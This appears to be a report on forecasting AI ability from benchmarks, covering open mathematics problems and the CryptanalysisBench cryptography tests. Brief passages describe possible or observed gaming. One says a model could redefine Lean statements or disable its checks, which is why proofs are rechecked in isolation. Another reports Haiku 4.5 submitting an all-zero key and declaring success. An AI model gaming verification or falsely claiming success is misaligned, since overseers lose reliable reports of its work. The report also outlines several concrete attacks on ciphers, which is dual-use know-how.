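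A "reasoning" score that predicts which models will complete long software tasks may be useful to a forecaster even if it measures something other than reasoning. Ho and colleagues take roughly this position. They accept that many benchmarks are unrealistic, contain errors and over-represent mathematics and reasoning, but say their combined index still predicts most scores well and matches users' impressions of which models are better. Costa also accepts forecasts that give dates, provided the forecaster specifies the version of each test and how the results were joined.

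This defence works only for targets on which the prediction has been checked, and in all the studies with hidden scores the target was another test. A misnamed benchmark can predict other benchmarks for years because they share features such as clear instructions and known answers. Open problems lack some of these features. To check the link to research, researchers would have to give the same open problems to many models with different ECI values and count the solutions. Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems is a start, but it covered only three models, and the two that solved nothing have almost the same ECI (161.1 and 162.5).

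## Trials and reported results on open mathematical problems

To measure how often AI solves open problems, a tester has to choose the problems and set the budget beforehand, then report the failures as well as the successes. Epoch AI did this in its test on Erdős problems. For most of the famous results of 2026, a company or one of its mathematicians instead chose a problem, ran a model on it and announced a solution.

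### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Erdős's problems range from passing questions to conjectures that have occupied whole fields. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website, which listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős he chose 68 that he considered especially hard and interesting. His main condition was that a solution by a person would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The selection is subjective and leans towards Bloom's own interests, with seven problems about Sidon sets, for instance.

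Each problem is a statement in Lean that the model must prove or disprove. The model works without human hints or internet access, but it has Lean, a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. An attempt ends when the model has a proof, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours. A separate program then recompiles any proof in isolation, because a model that controls its own machine could redefine a term in the statement or switch off Lean's checks.

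Of the five models tested, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated its costs at Sol's rates, which were about half of Astra's real rates. Astra's real budget was therefore larger than $300. To correct for this, Epoch AI excluded a third solution, which had actually cost $405.

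Astra's lead over the other models is probably real. It solved two of the 68 problems and they solved none, which is weak evidence on its own, because a model with a 3% chance on every problem would solve none of them in about one run out of eight. But when Epoch AI had Astra repeat both problems, it solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. The other models had one attempt at each and failed.

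Further attempts with larger budgets and different harnesses brought Astra's total to five:

| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subset sums of n whole numbers differ, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2^n | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Graphs as close as one likes to two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
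| 126 | The sums of pairs from n whole numbers involve far more than log n different primes | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent for avoiding some two-colourable graph | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The question is how small the largest number can be as a fraction of 2^n. For the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, the fraction is a half. Earlier mathematicians had found sets that brought it down to 0.22, and Astra showed that it can be as small as one likes.

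The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline. A *tree* is a connected graph with no closed loops, and the conjecture is that a graph with $n$ vertices and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with $k$ vertices. For $k=3$ this only means that if there are more than $n/2$ edges, two of them must share a vertex. Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. For every possible ordering of the vertices, count how many of the later vertices are joined to the first one. If the graph has $m$ edges, these counts add up to $2m(n-1)!$. An inductive argument shows that the total can't exceed $(k-2)\,n!$ unless the graph contains the tree. Without the tree, therefore,

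$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2}$$

and any graph with more edges than that must contain it. Mathematicians had proved many special cases in the sixty years since 1962, but had missed this argument.

Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts together, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 it spent on the benchmark run, and got two and a half times as many solutions. Astra's 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. If each attempt had a 1.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 95%.

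### The gap between 97.6% and 3%

Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. If difficulty alone explained the gap between this score and its result on the Erdős problems, the difference in difficulty would be about 7 units under the Rasch formula, compared with 6 in the earlier worked example. But the Erdős problems also differ in requiring a Lean proof within a fixed budget.

Larger budgets and repeated attempts together raised the share of solved problems from 3% to 7%, so the budget made little difference, at least at this scale.

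The effect of Lean is harder to judge. Its library lacks many of the theorems that research proofs rely on. Astra's proofs for problems 74, 126 and 548 are elementary, and the last two are also short. This could be because Lean filtered out arguments that depend on deep theorems, or because these were the easiest problems on the list. Experts could check for filtering by searching the failed attempts for correct arguments that never became Lean code.

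A trial without Lean suggests that problem difficulty matters most. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. They gave the public a week to solve the problems with AI. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that many claimed solutions arrived within days. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, looked at many of them and found most to be bogus and a few possibly correct. Martin Hairer, one of the organisers, had overlooked a partial proof of his own problem in an archived copy of his website. Contestants could try as often as they liked and submit only their best attempts, so this round could not produce a success rate.

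For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 resulting proofs double-blind, as a journal would, with two or three referees per proof. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That counts the best of the four systems on each problem, so a single system may have done much worse. It is still far above 3%, although both trials asked for proofs of research-level statements. The main difference is that the First Proof organisers already had short proofs of their statements. A model that can prove what a specialist has recently proved may still have little chance on a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades.

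### FrontierMath Open Problems

Epoch AI has another benchmark of unsolved problems, which avoids Lean in a different way. FrontierMath Open Problems includes only questions whose answer is an object that a program can check, such as a polynomial or an algorithm. It started in early 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by August. The mathematicians who contribute them rate the significance of a solution on four levels:

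- *Moderately interesting*: a construction that improves a bound on certain Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a graph must be before some pattern is unavoidable.
- *Solid result*: a family of algebraic surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points.
- *Major advance*: a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular symmetry group, the last of its kind for which nobody has found one.
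- *Breakthrough*: an algorithm that decides whether one can untie a given knot by passing the string through itself once.

Contributors also guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of solving the problem. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and several warned that these might be no better than noise.

No one had solved any of the 14 problems when the benchmark launched. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could solve easier versions with known answers but made little headway on the open problems. Epoch AI observed that the models sometimes recognised a problem as open and gave up. Epoch AI removes a problem once anybody solves it, since later models could look up the answer, so the benchmark has no running percentage of problems solved to compare with Tier 4. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the unit distance problem, which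 is not in this benchmark, as its example of a significant AI contribution.

Failures on this benchmark are hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution in the required form, and in July 2026 it removed two because their checking programs could miss correct answers. The benchmark's main value is that mathematicians rate each problem's significance before any AI solves it, so nobody can inflate an easy result or dismiss a hard one as trivial in hindsight.

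### When "solved" meant "found in the library"

Early AI work on Erdős problems shows why such ratings help. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that already contained the solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others. Google's Gemini traced problem 1089 to an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

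By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", according to Scientific American, which drew on a page started by the mathematician Terence Tao. Most of these were existing solutions found in the literature, like Sawhney's. In other cases, a model combined existing theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician, and in at least two cases it produced an original proof with little human input. A forecaster who counted all 100 as discoveries would have overestimated the rate of original, largely unaided proofs by a factor of up to fifty.

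Original proofs also differ widely in importance. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He roughly estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved three to five problems as significant as the 68 in the benchmark.

Even a fully automatic trial can leave it unclear how many problems were solved. George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, and it resolved nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, those nine statements belong to seven problems, and the system unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. For the other three, it had proved a part or a variant, or the answer depended on what "density" meant.

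### What an announcement leaves out

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao listed what is usually missing from reports of AI solving a problem. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often leave out the cost and rarely publish the prompts, which may contain much mathematical guidance. It is also often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models are seldom tried on the same problem, so a report can't show when models first became able to solve it.

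Unreported failures matter most for forecasting. If a company announces three solutions after trying four problems, its model can probably solve the next one too, but if it tried 400, the chance is below 1%. The choice of problems also matters, because a mathematician who knows the field may pick ones that are nearly solved already.

### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. A later project translated the proof into Lean code, so the result no longer depends on human checking alone. Bloom counts the disproof among the AI solutions that mark a "watershed moment", because the problem was famous and many mathematicians had published partial results on it.

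Benchmark scores gave some general warning but didn't indicate when the first success would come. The highest score on the uncorrected Tier 4 was 48% that month. Under the simple model, a first success should come well before the benchmark saturates if people try many problems, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many it tried. In July Epoch AI added that even the best AI results so far had applied known techniques rather than developed new theory.

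The Jacobian conjecture says that a map whose coordinates are polynomials has an inverse that is also polynomial if its Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. This determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The counterexample also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, but it does not disprove the two-dimensional case.

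Adamczewski and Bloom list the result among AI's solutions without naming anyone who checked it. But the counterexample is explicit, so anyone with a computer algebra system can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same point.

The Jacobian counterexample is the only famous result in this section whose model has public scores on both kinds of test. Fable 5 solved about 90% of Tier 4 but, some weeks after the Jacobian result, none of the 68 Erdős problems. A forecaster who had seen the zero first would hardly have expected the counterexample. Several differences could explain this. A counterexample needs no long proof, and Alpöge, an expert who could steer the search, had no $300 limit and did not have to use Lean. We cannot tell how much each difference contributed without a record of what he asked the model and how often it failed.

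### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that this can happen.

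OpenAI disclosed more than usual about its Navier–Stokes effort. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related but easier Euler equations. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they produced a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6–10 million, which is at least 20,000 times what Epoch AI allowed for an Erdős problem.

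The company had tried its model on all six open Millennium problems and a few other important problems, and it announced a solution to one of the six. Reported discoveries rarely come with a known number of failures, as this one does, but six problems are far too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

The choice of problem also made success more likely. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that others had resolved two Millennium problems, and Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be solved next. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was working on it with Alpöge, using OpenAI's chatbot among other tools. He believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies having used their prompts or proofs. If hints about the method reached the agents, the result is weaker evidence of what they could do alone.

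The Lean code compiles, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says mathematicians seem to agree that the result is correct. He and others find the 166-page paper nearly unreadable, and a Cambridge team later found that the code does not follow the paper's argument. The Clay Institute had not accepted the solution when OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force acting on the fluid. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside their team had reported checking the paper by the end of that month, and a numerical certificate the proof needs was still missing.

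Public scores did not indicate that this result was coming. A week before the announcement, Epoch AI had called AI breakthroughs in mathematics "real but still fairly uncommon". That was a fair description of what Astra could do on a budget of $300, but OpenAI had a stronger model that outsiders couldn't test and was willing to spend millions of dollars on one problem.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they are internally consistent, though he does not claim to understand them. His check does not show whether each Lean statement matches the problem in the manuscript, and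 someone still has to read the manuscripts that have no Lean proof.

Some of the manuscripts address problems on Epoch AI's fixed list, which gives an independent measure of their importance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, counting solutions from any source, and that OpenAI's release had solved many of them at once. The 17 include the five that Astra solved, so the solved share rose from 7% to 25% in about two months, and 12 of the 63 problems that Astra had never solved now had solutions. Astra's repeated failures accurately reflected its own ability but were a poor guide to what the next model would solve with a different budget.

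### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. A zero is an input for which the function's value is zero. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the standard estimate, and if the hypothesis is true, that number stays as close to the estimate as possible. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with an internal version of Claude. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines.

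Specialists checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the proof library without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, whose wording experts had already vetted. Several separately written programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

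People have started to make the proof readable. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version about 76,000 lines long. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it a day later. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page account of the main idea, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes its president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the institute's rules date from "a pre-AI era".

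Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length Alpöge's unusually detailed account of how he and Claude divided the work. The mathematician Stepanov long ago proved a simpler version of the hypothesis, for algebraic curves. Alpöge had a simple setting in which two newer ideas reproduced a result of this kind, and he steered the work towards an analogous setting for the whole numbers. Claude then "far outpaced" him. One of its main contributions was to suggest repeating a certain transformation about √X times when studying the primes up to X. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out.

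The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this result answers the earlier complaint that AI may have been solving famous problems that happened to suit it, because people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a test for decades. He is right that this target was not a convenient one. However, the number of failed attempts is still unknown. There was probably at least one, since OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem and produced no proof of this one. The result also shows what an outstanding number theorist and a model can do together in about six weeks, rather than what the model can do alone.

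No one could have predicted the date from public benchmark scores. Anthropic's model was internal, the released Claude models had solved none of the 68 Erdős problems in late summer, and Tier 4 was already saturated.

### Will the abilities stay uneven?

In early 2026 Epoch AI interviewed Litt about the future of AI in mathematics. He suggested thinking of a model as one mathematician who is very good at some problems and bad at others. In his view, research ability has many dimensions, which is why even excellent mathematicians can't prove each other's theorems. He also thought the leading models differed much less from one another than people do.

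Litt's more specific claims were soon outdated. He considered models weak in number theory and algebraic geometry, the fields of the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture. He also predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem autonomously within ten years, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about six months later. Whether that proof was autonomous is debatable, because people chose the problem and may have contributed more. But Litt had also given a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years, and said that AI's progress had hardly changed his estimate.

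His general point has held up better. Astra solved two Erdős problems on every attempt but solved none of 56 others in 172 attempts. Its ability may be uneven, or it may have one overall level of ability and the problems may differ greatly in difficulty. Separating these explanations would require several models that each solve a fair number of open problems. If they solve different ones, ability has several dimensions. So far, only Astra has solved any open problems under Epoch AI's conditions.

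In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The 51 Erdős problems still open at the end of October don't count against his view, because people haven't solved them either. AI has recently been faster than people on problems that both have tried for a long time.

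Alpöge's own account is better evidence against Yates, since a person chose the approach. Litt has written that in his research, finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. Others emphasise understanding, including Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who responded to the Riemann proof with "Now the work on RH can begin," according to Hindustan Times. Models are useful for that work too, as Rubinstein used three of them to write his account of the argument. FrontierMath Erdős, FrontierMath Open Problems and First Proof all give the model a problem that a mathematician has chosen, so they don't measure how well a model would choose one itself.

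## A controlled test of cryptanalysis: CryptanalysisBench

Mathematics has separate benchmarks, with different rules, for problems with known answers and for open problems. CryptanalysisBench, released by Fluri and colleagues in July 2026, includes both kinds of problem. Some of its cryptographic schemes have published practical attacks and others have none. Models attack all of them with the same tools and time limit, and a program runs every attack to check it.

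### Earlier tests of cryptography

Earlier tests used puzzles instead of real schemes. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encoded 501 short texts in nine ways, from Morse code to AES, and asked seven models to read them from the prompt alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 98% of the texts exactly when each letter was shifted three places along the alphabet, and 96% of those in Morse code. It reproduced at most 1% of those in the centuries-old Vigenère cipher, which varies the shift from letter to letter. Maskey and colleagues concluded that the models could read only encodings common in their training data. All the models failed on AES, but this is uninformative because nobody can read AES text without its random 128-bit key. *CipherBank* (2025) found that even early reasoning models such as o1 had large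 gaps in their ability to decrypt classical ciphers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AICrypto*, came closer to real cryptanalysis. They gave 17 models, most of them from 2025, three kinds of task and compared them with human experts:

- On 135 multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's o3 made three mistakes and the best expert made eight.
- On 30 proofs from university courses, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 85% of the points and the experts 94%.
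- On 150 capture-the-flag challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56%, while experts solved 81% of the 100 they tried.

One of the challenges uses RSA, which encrypts a number $m$ by raising it to a public power and keeping the remainder on division by $n$, the product of two secret primes. The author of the challenge encrypted the same $m$ with the powers 71 and 101, giving ciphertexts $c_1$ and $c_2$, and used the same $n$ both times. Because $37 \times 71 - 26 \times 101 = 1$,

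$$c_1^{37} \cdot c_2^{-26} \equiv m^{37\times 71 - 26\times 101} = m \pmod n$$

so anyone who has both ciphertexts can calculate $m$ without finding the primes. This is a well-known mistake, and o3 recognised it and wrote the program. Wang and colleagues found that models did well on such familiar weaknesses and badly on challenges that needed more advanced mathematics. A high score would therefore show mainly that a model can recognise mistakes that challenge authors like to plant.

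### What CryptanalysisBench contains

CryptanalysisBench has 191 tasks, each based on a real cryptographic scheme. Of these, 183 come from four NIST contests and include ciphers, hash functions, digital signatures and methods for agreeing on a secret key. Fluri and colleagues sorted the tasks by what people already know about them.

- **Tier 1** has 49 schemes with a known practical attack. Nearly all are contest entries that NIST eliminated in the first or second round.
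- **Tier 2** has 142 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack, apart from four whose known attacks were too slow for Tier 1. AES is one of the 142. Models attack each scheme at full strength and in easy, medium and hard weakened variants.
- **The challenge set** takes seven widely used ciphers from Tier 2 and removes rounds until an attack is known, but one that costs too much to run.

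The weakened variants of AES have four, five and six rounds, as is customary in cryptanalysis. Most other schemes have no customary settings, so Fluri and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 propose them. They wanted an attack to take between 2^30 and 2^40 operations on the easy variant, up to 2^60 on the medium one and up to 2^80 on the hard one. They warn that it is difficult to check whether a variant falls in the intended range.

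A submitted attack may run for two hours on eight processor cores. At a billion operations per second per core, that is roughly 2^46 operations. Even a hard variant at the bottom of the range would need 2^60 operations, about 20,000 times as many. So if a model breaks a hard variant, either it has found a better attack than expected or the variant is weaker than intended.

The challenge set is harder still. Its easiest target by this measure is 14 of the 22 rounds of the small cipher Speck. The best known attack on those 14 rounds takes about 2^60.6 operations. To score, a model would have to find an attack that takes about 30,000 times fewer operations.

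### From source code to a verified attack

One example task uses SpoC, a scheme from NIST's contest for cryptography on small devices. SpoC hides a message and lets the recipient detect any change to it. It keeps an internal block of bits, the *state*, which initially contains the secret key. It scrambles the state with a public procedure that anyone can run backwards.

1. The model gets an isolated machine with SpoC's source code, a description of the available security games and a tool for sending queries. The key is on a separate machine, so the model cannot read it from memory.
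2. In the code, the model finds that SpoC leaves out a scrambling step at the start if both the message and the data sent along with it are empty.
3. The model chooses the game of recovering the key. It requests two encryptions, one of an empty message and one of a message a single block long. Together the answers reveal the whole state after only one scrambling.
4. The model runs the scrambling backwards, which gives the original state and with it the 128-bit key.
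5. The model writes all this as a script. The verifier then starts a new game with a fresh random key and runs the script, which wins only if the key it recovers correctly decrypts test messages.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both found this attack in separate runs, with the same two queries. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of it. Previously published attacks either worked only on versions of SpoC with fewer steps or needed large amounts of data against a smaller version.

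Models have two hours to develop an attack and may not look up the scheme or attacks on it. Each model gets two attempts at every task and needs to succeed only once. Models are also told that the scheme can be broken efficiently, even in Tier 2, where nobody knows whether that is true. The scores may therefore overstate what the same models would find if they had to judge for themselves whether a scheme is worth attacking. On FrontierMath Open Problems, models sometimes gave up once they recognised a problem as open.

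### The results by difficulty

The table below shows how many schemes each model broke. The Tier 2 totals are calculated from percentages that Fluri and colleagues report. The numbers in brackets include only attacks on the mathematics of the scheme, not those that exploit bugs in its code, gaps in its specification or faults in the weakened variants.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easy | Tier 2, hard | Tier 2, full strength |
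|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 20 (13) | 12 (about 1) | 6 (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 31 (21) | 10 (about 1) | 8 (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 24 (17) | 11 (about 1) | 9 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 27 (16) | 12 (about 1) | 10 (0) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 50 (38) | 24 (about 8) | 12 (2) |

In Tier 1, the models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes, and about 78% of each model's successes exploited the scheme's design. The 24 schemes that all five models broke have weaknesses visible in the source code. One is a hash function that at some point reduces everything to 32 bits, so different messages can easily have the same hash. Another scheme's decryption is simple linear algebra.

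In Tier 2, the total numbers of breaks understate the drop from easy variants to full-strength schemes. Mythos 5 broke about four times as many easy variants as full-strength schemes, but the ratio is 19 to 1 when counting only attacks on the mathematics. The other models had almost no mathematical attacks on the hard variants, although their totals there are still 10 to 12.

The attacks on easy variants mostly apply textbook methods that work because the scheme has been weakened, so we learn little from them about the full scheme. Weakening also broke some variants by accident. In the weakened version of the hash function Twister, the last part of a message no longer affects the fingerprint, so two messages that differ only there collide. Each model has eight or nine successes on variants broken by accident.

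Most failures came after the model had already found the right weakness. Some models tried to recover the key when forging a message would have been easier and would also have counted. Others gave the problem to a general-purpose solver that did not finish in time. To test how much knowing the attack would help, Fluri and colleagues added a paper or forum post describing it to the Tier 1 tasks. The number of schemes broken rose from 36 to 45 for Opus 4.8, from 37 to 40 for Sonnet 5 and from 42 to 44 for Mythos 5.

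CryptanalysisBench concludes that the main obstacle in Tier 1 is turning an attack into working code. The experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to, because in nearly half of the successes the model never opened the document. On one scheme, Sonnet 5 classed the document as a leaked solution and broke the scheme without reading it. But the transcripts of the failures also support the conclusion.

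### Fourteen full-strength breaks, two design flaws

At least one model broke 14 of the Tier 2 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploit bugs in the designers' submitted code. In EMBLEM's code, for example, a function returns an unset value, which fills part of the public key with zeros.

Two more schemes, LIMA and DAGS, have incomplete specifications. In LIMA's security game, the attacker may have any encrypted message decrypted except the target. But LIMA's specification doesn't require programs to reject unusual ways of writing a number, like writing 7 as 007. The attacker can therefore rewrite the target in different bytes, have the new version decrypted and read the answer. All five models found this attack. The designers are partly at fault, because a program can follow the specification exactly and still be insecure, but adding one sentence to the specification would fix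 the problem.

The remaining two, SpoC and KINDI, have flaws in the designs themselves. KINDI is a post-quantum method for agreeing on a shared secret key. The sender sends a ciphertext, and the recipient calculates the key from it. In schemes like this, an attacker can often learn the recipient's secret by sending slightly altered ciphertexts and watching how the recipient reacts.

In a much simplified, invented example, the recipient adds a secret number between 1 and 40 to the ciphertext and rounds the sum to the nearest hundred. The attacker sends ciphertexts 100, 101, 102 and so on. The result stays at 100 until the attacker sends 127, when it jumps to 200. The sum must then be 150, so the secret is 23.

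Designers usually prevent this by having the recipient encrypt the result again and reject the original ciphertext unless the new one matches it exactly. KINDI's designers left this check out to save time, arguing that it was unnecessary because they had proved that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. The proof is wrong, since small changes to a ciphertext can leave the key unchanged. Mythos 5 used this flaw to recover the recipient's secret, and Fluri and colleagues believe that nobody had published the error before. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026), a co-designer of the Tier 2 hash function BLAKE, expects models to find more mistakes in security proofs.

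The model did not break the hard problem underlying either scheme, which is a scrambling procedure for SpoC and a mathematical problem for KINDI. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports the same pattern from a different project, in which AI agents proposed and tested attacks and a researcher decided which ones were real. Eight published constructions failed at their stated settings or did not meet their claims. They include an electronic voting scheme that was supposed to prevent voters from proving how they had voted, and a commitment scheme (the digital version of a sealed envelope) that can be opened to show any message. Each reported failure was in the construction built on the hard problem, not in the problem itself.

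The flaws found in SpoC and KINDI are real discoveries, but probably not among the hardest to make. Both schemes lost their contests, and cryptanalysts tend to stop working on a scheme once it is eliminated. Fluri and colleagues think some Tier 2 schemes have survived mainly because few people have attacked them. Finding a new flaw in a neglected scheme is weaker evidence of expert-level skill than finding one in a scheme that specialists are still trying to break.

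### Eight Claude models on the same 49 schemes

Fluri and colleagues also ran older Claude models on Tier 1, which gives the nearest thing to a series over time.

| Model | Release | Tier 1 schemes broken, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 34 |
| Opus 4.7 | by May 2026 | 34 |
| Opus 4.8 | May to July 2026 | 36 |
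| Sonnet 5 | May to July 2026 | 37 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 42 |

Fluri and colleagues give no mathematics scores for these models. The closest comparison is FrontierMath Tier 4, where scores rose from under 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% for Claude Fable 5, partly because of the corrected answer key. Claude models improved at both mathematics and cryptanalysis between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, but they also improved at nearly everything else, so this can't show that one score predicts the other.

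The eight models are also not independent observations, because they come from one developer and share much of their training. They differ in size as well. Haiku is the smallest, and its score of zero reflects its size more than its release date. If the 49 schemes are treated as a sample, chance alone would move a score of 34 by about three schemes either way, so the order of the models scoring between 30 and 37 is uncertain. Opus 4.8 failed on three schemes that Opus 4.7 had broken, because it chose a harder game than it needed to.

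### Could the jump from 9 to 30 have been foreseen?

Suppose a forecaster had given the test to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to predict the scores for February 2026. This is hypothetical, because the benchmark did not exist until July 2026. The best models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, or about 6 points in five months. If Tier 1 had a slope between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the forecast would have been between 13 and 21 schemes. Opus 4.6 actually broke 30 and Sonnet 4.6 broke 34.

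Extrapolating from Cybench, a related security test, would have overestimated how many Tier 1 schemes Sonnet 4.6 broke. Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on Cybench and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 20. If the odds on Tier 1 had grown by the same factor, Sonnet 4.6 would have broken 40 schemes. This estimate uses a score that only became available when the model did, so it isn't a forecast in the full sense. The two Cybench results also come from different testers, and 96% is so near the ceiling that the factor of 20 is very uncertain.

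The best warning that scores would rise sharply was in the transcripts. Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly named the right weakness and the intended attack, then submitted a placeholder or a search that could never finish. On a scheme called BIG QUAKE, it worked out the hidden structure and correctly ruled out the obvious method, but could not write the code. Many schemes must therefore have been just out of its reach, and a forecaster who expected models to get better at programming had reason to expect the rise. Pass-or-fail scoring hid these near misses, as it does in some reported cases of emergent abilities. Partial credit for a correct diagnosis would have made them visible in the scores.

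Haiku 4.5 showed no such sign. It often treated the scheme as a black box without reading the code, then submitted a key made of zeros and declared success.

A forecaster who extrapolated from the jump would then have overestimated the next model. If the odds of breaking a scheme had grown by the same factor from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 as from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 would have broken 47 schemes, but it broke 37.

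### Two hours against sixteen

When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes in Tier 1, five more than before. That gain equals the difference between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 at two hours. In Tier 2, the number of schemes Mythos 5 broke in at least one version rose from 61 to 75.

The extra schemes include SIKE, a post-quantum method that reached the fourth round of NIST's contest before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it. No model broke SIKE within two hours, even with access to their paper. With the longer time limit, Mythos 5 produced a working version of their attack after 8.9 hours.

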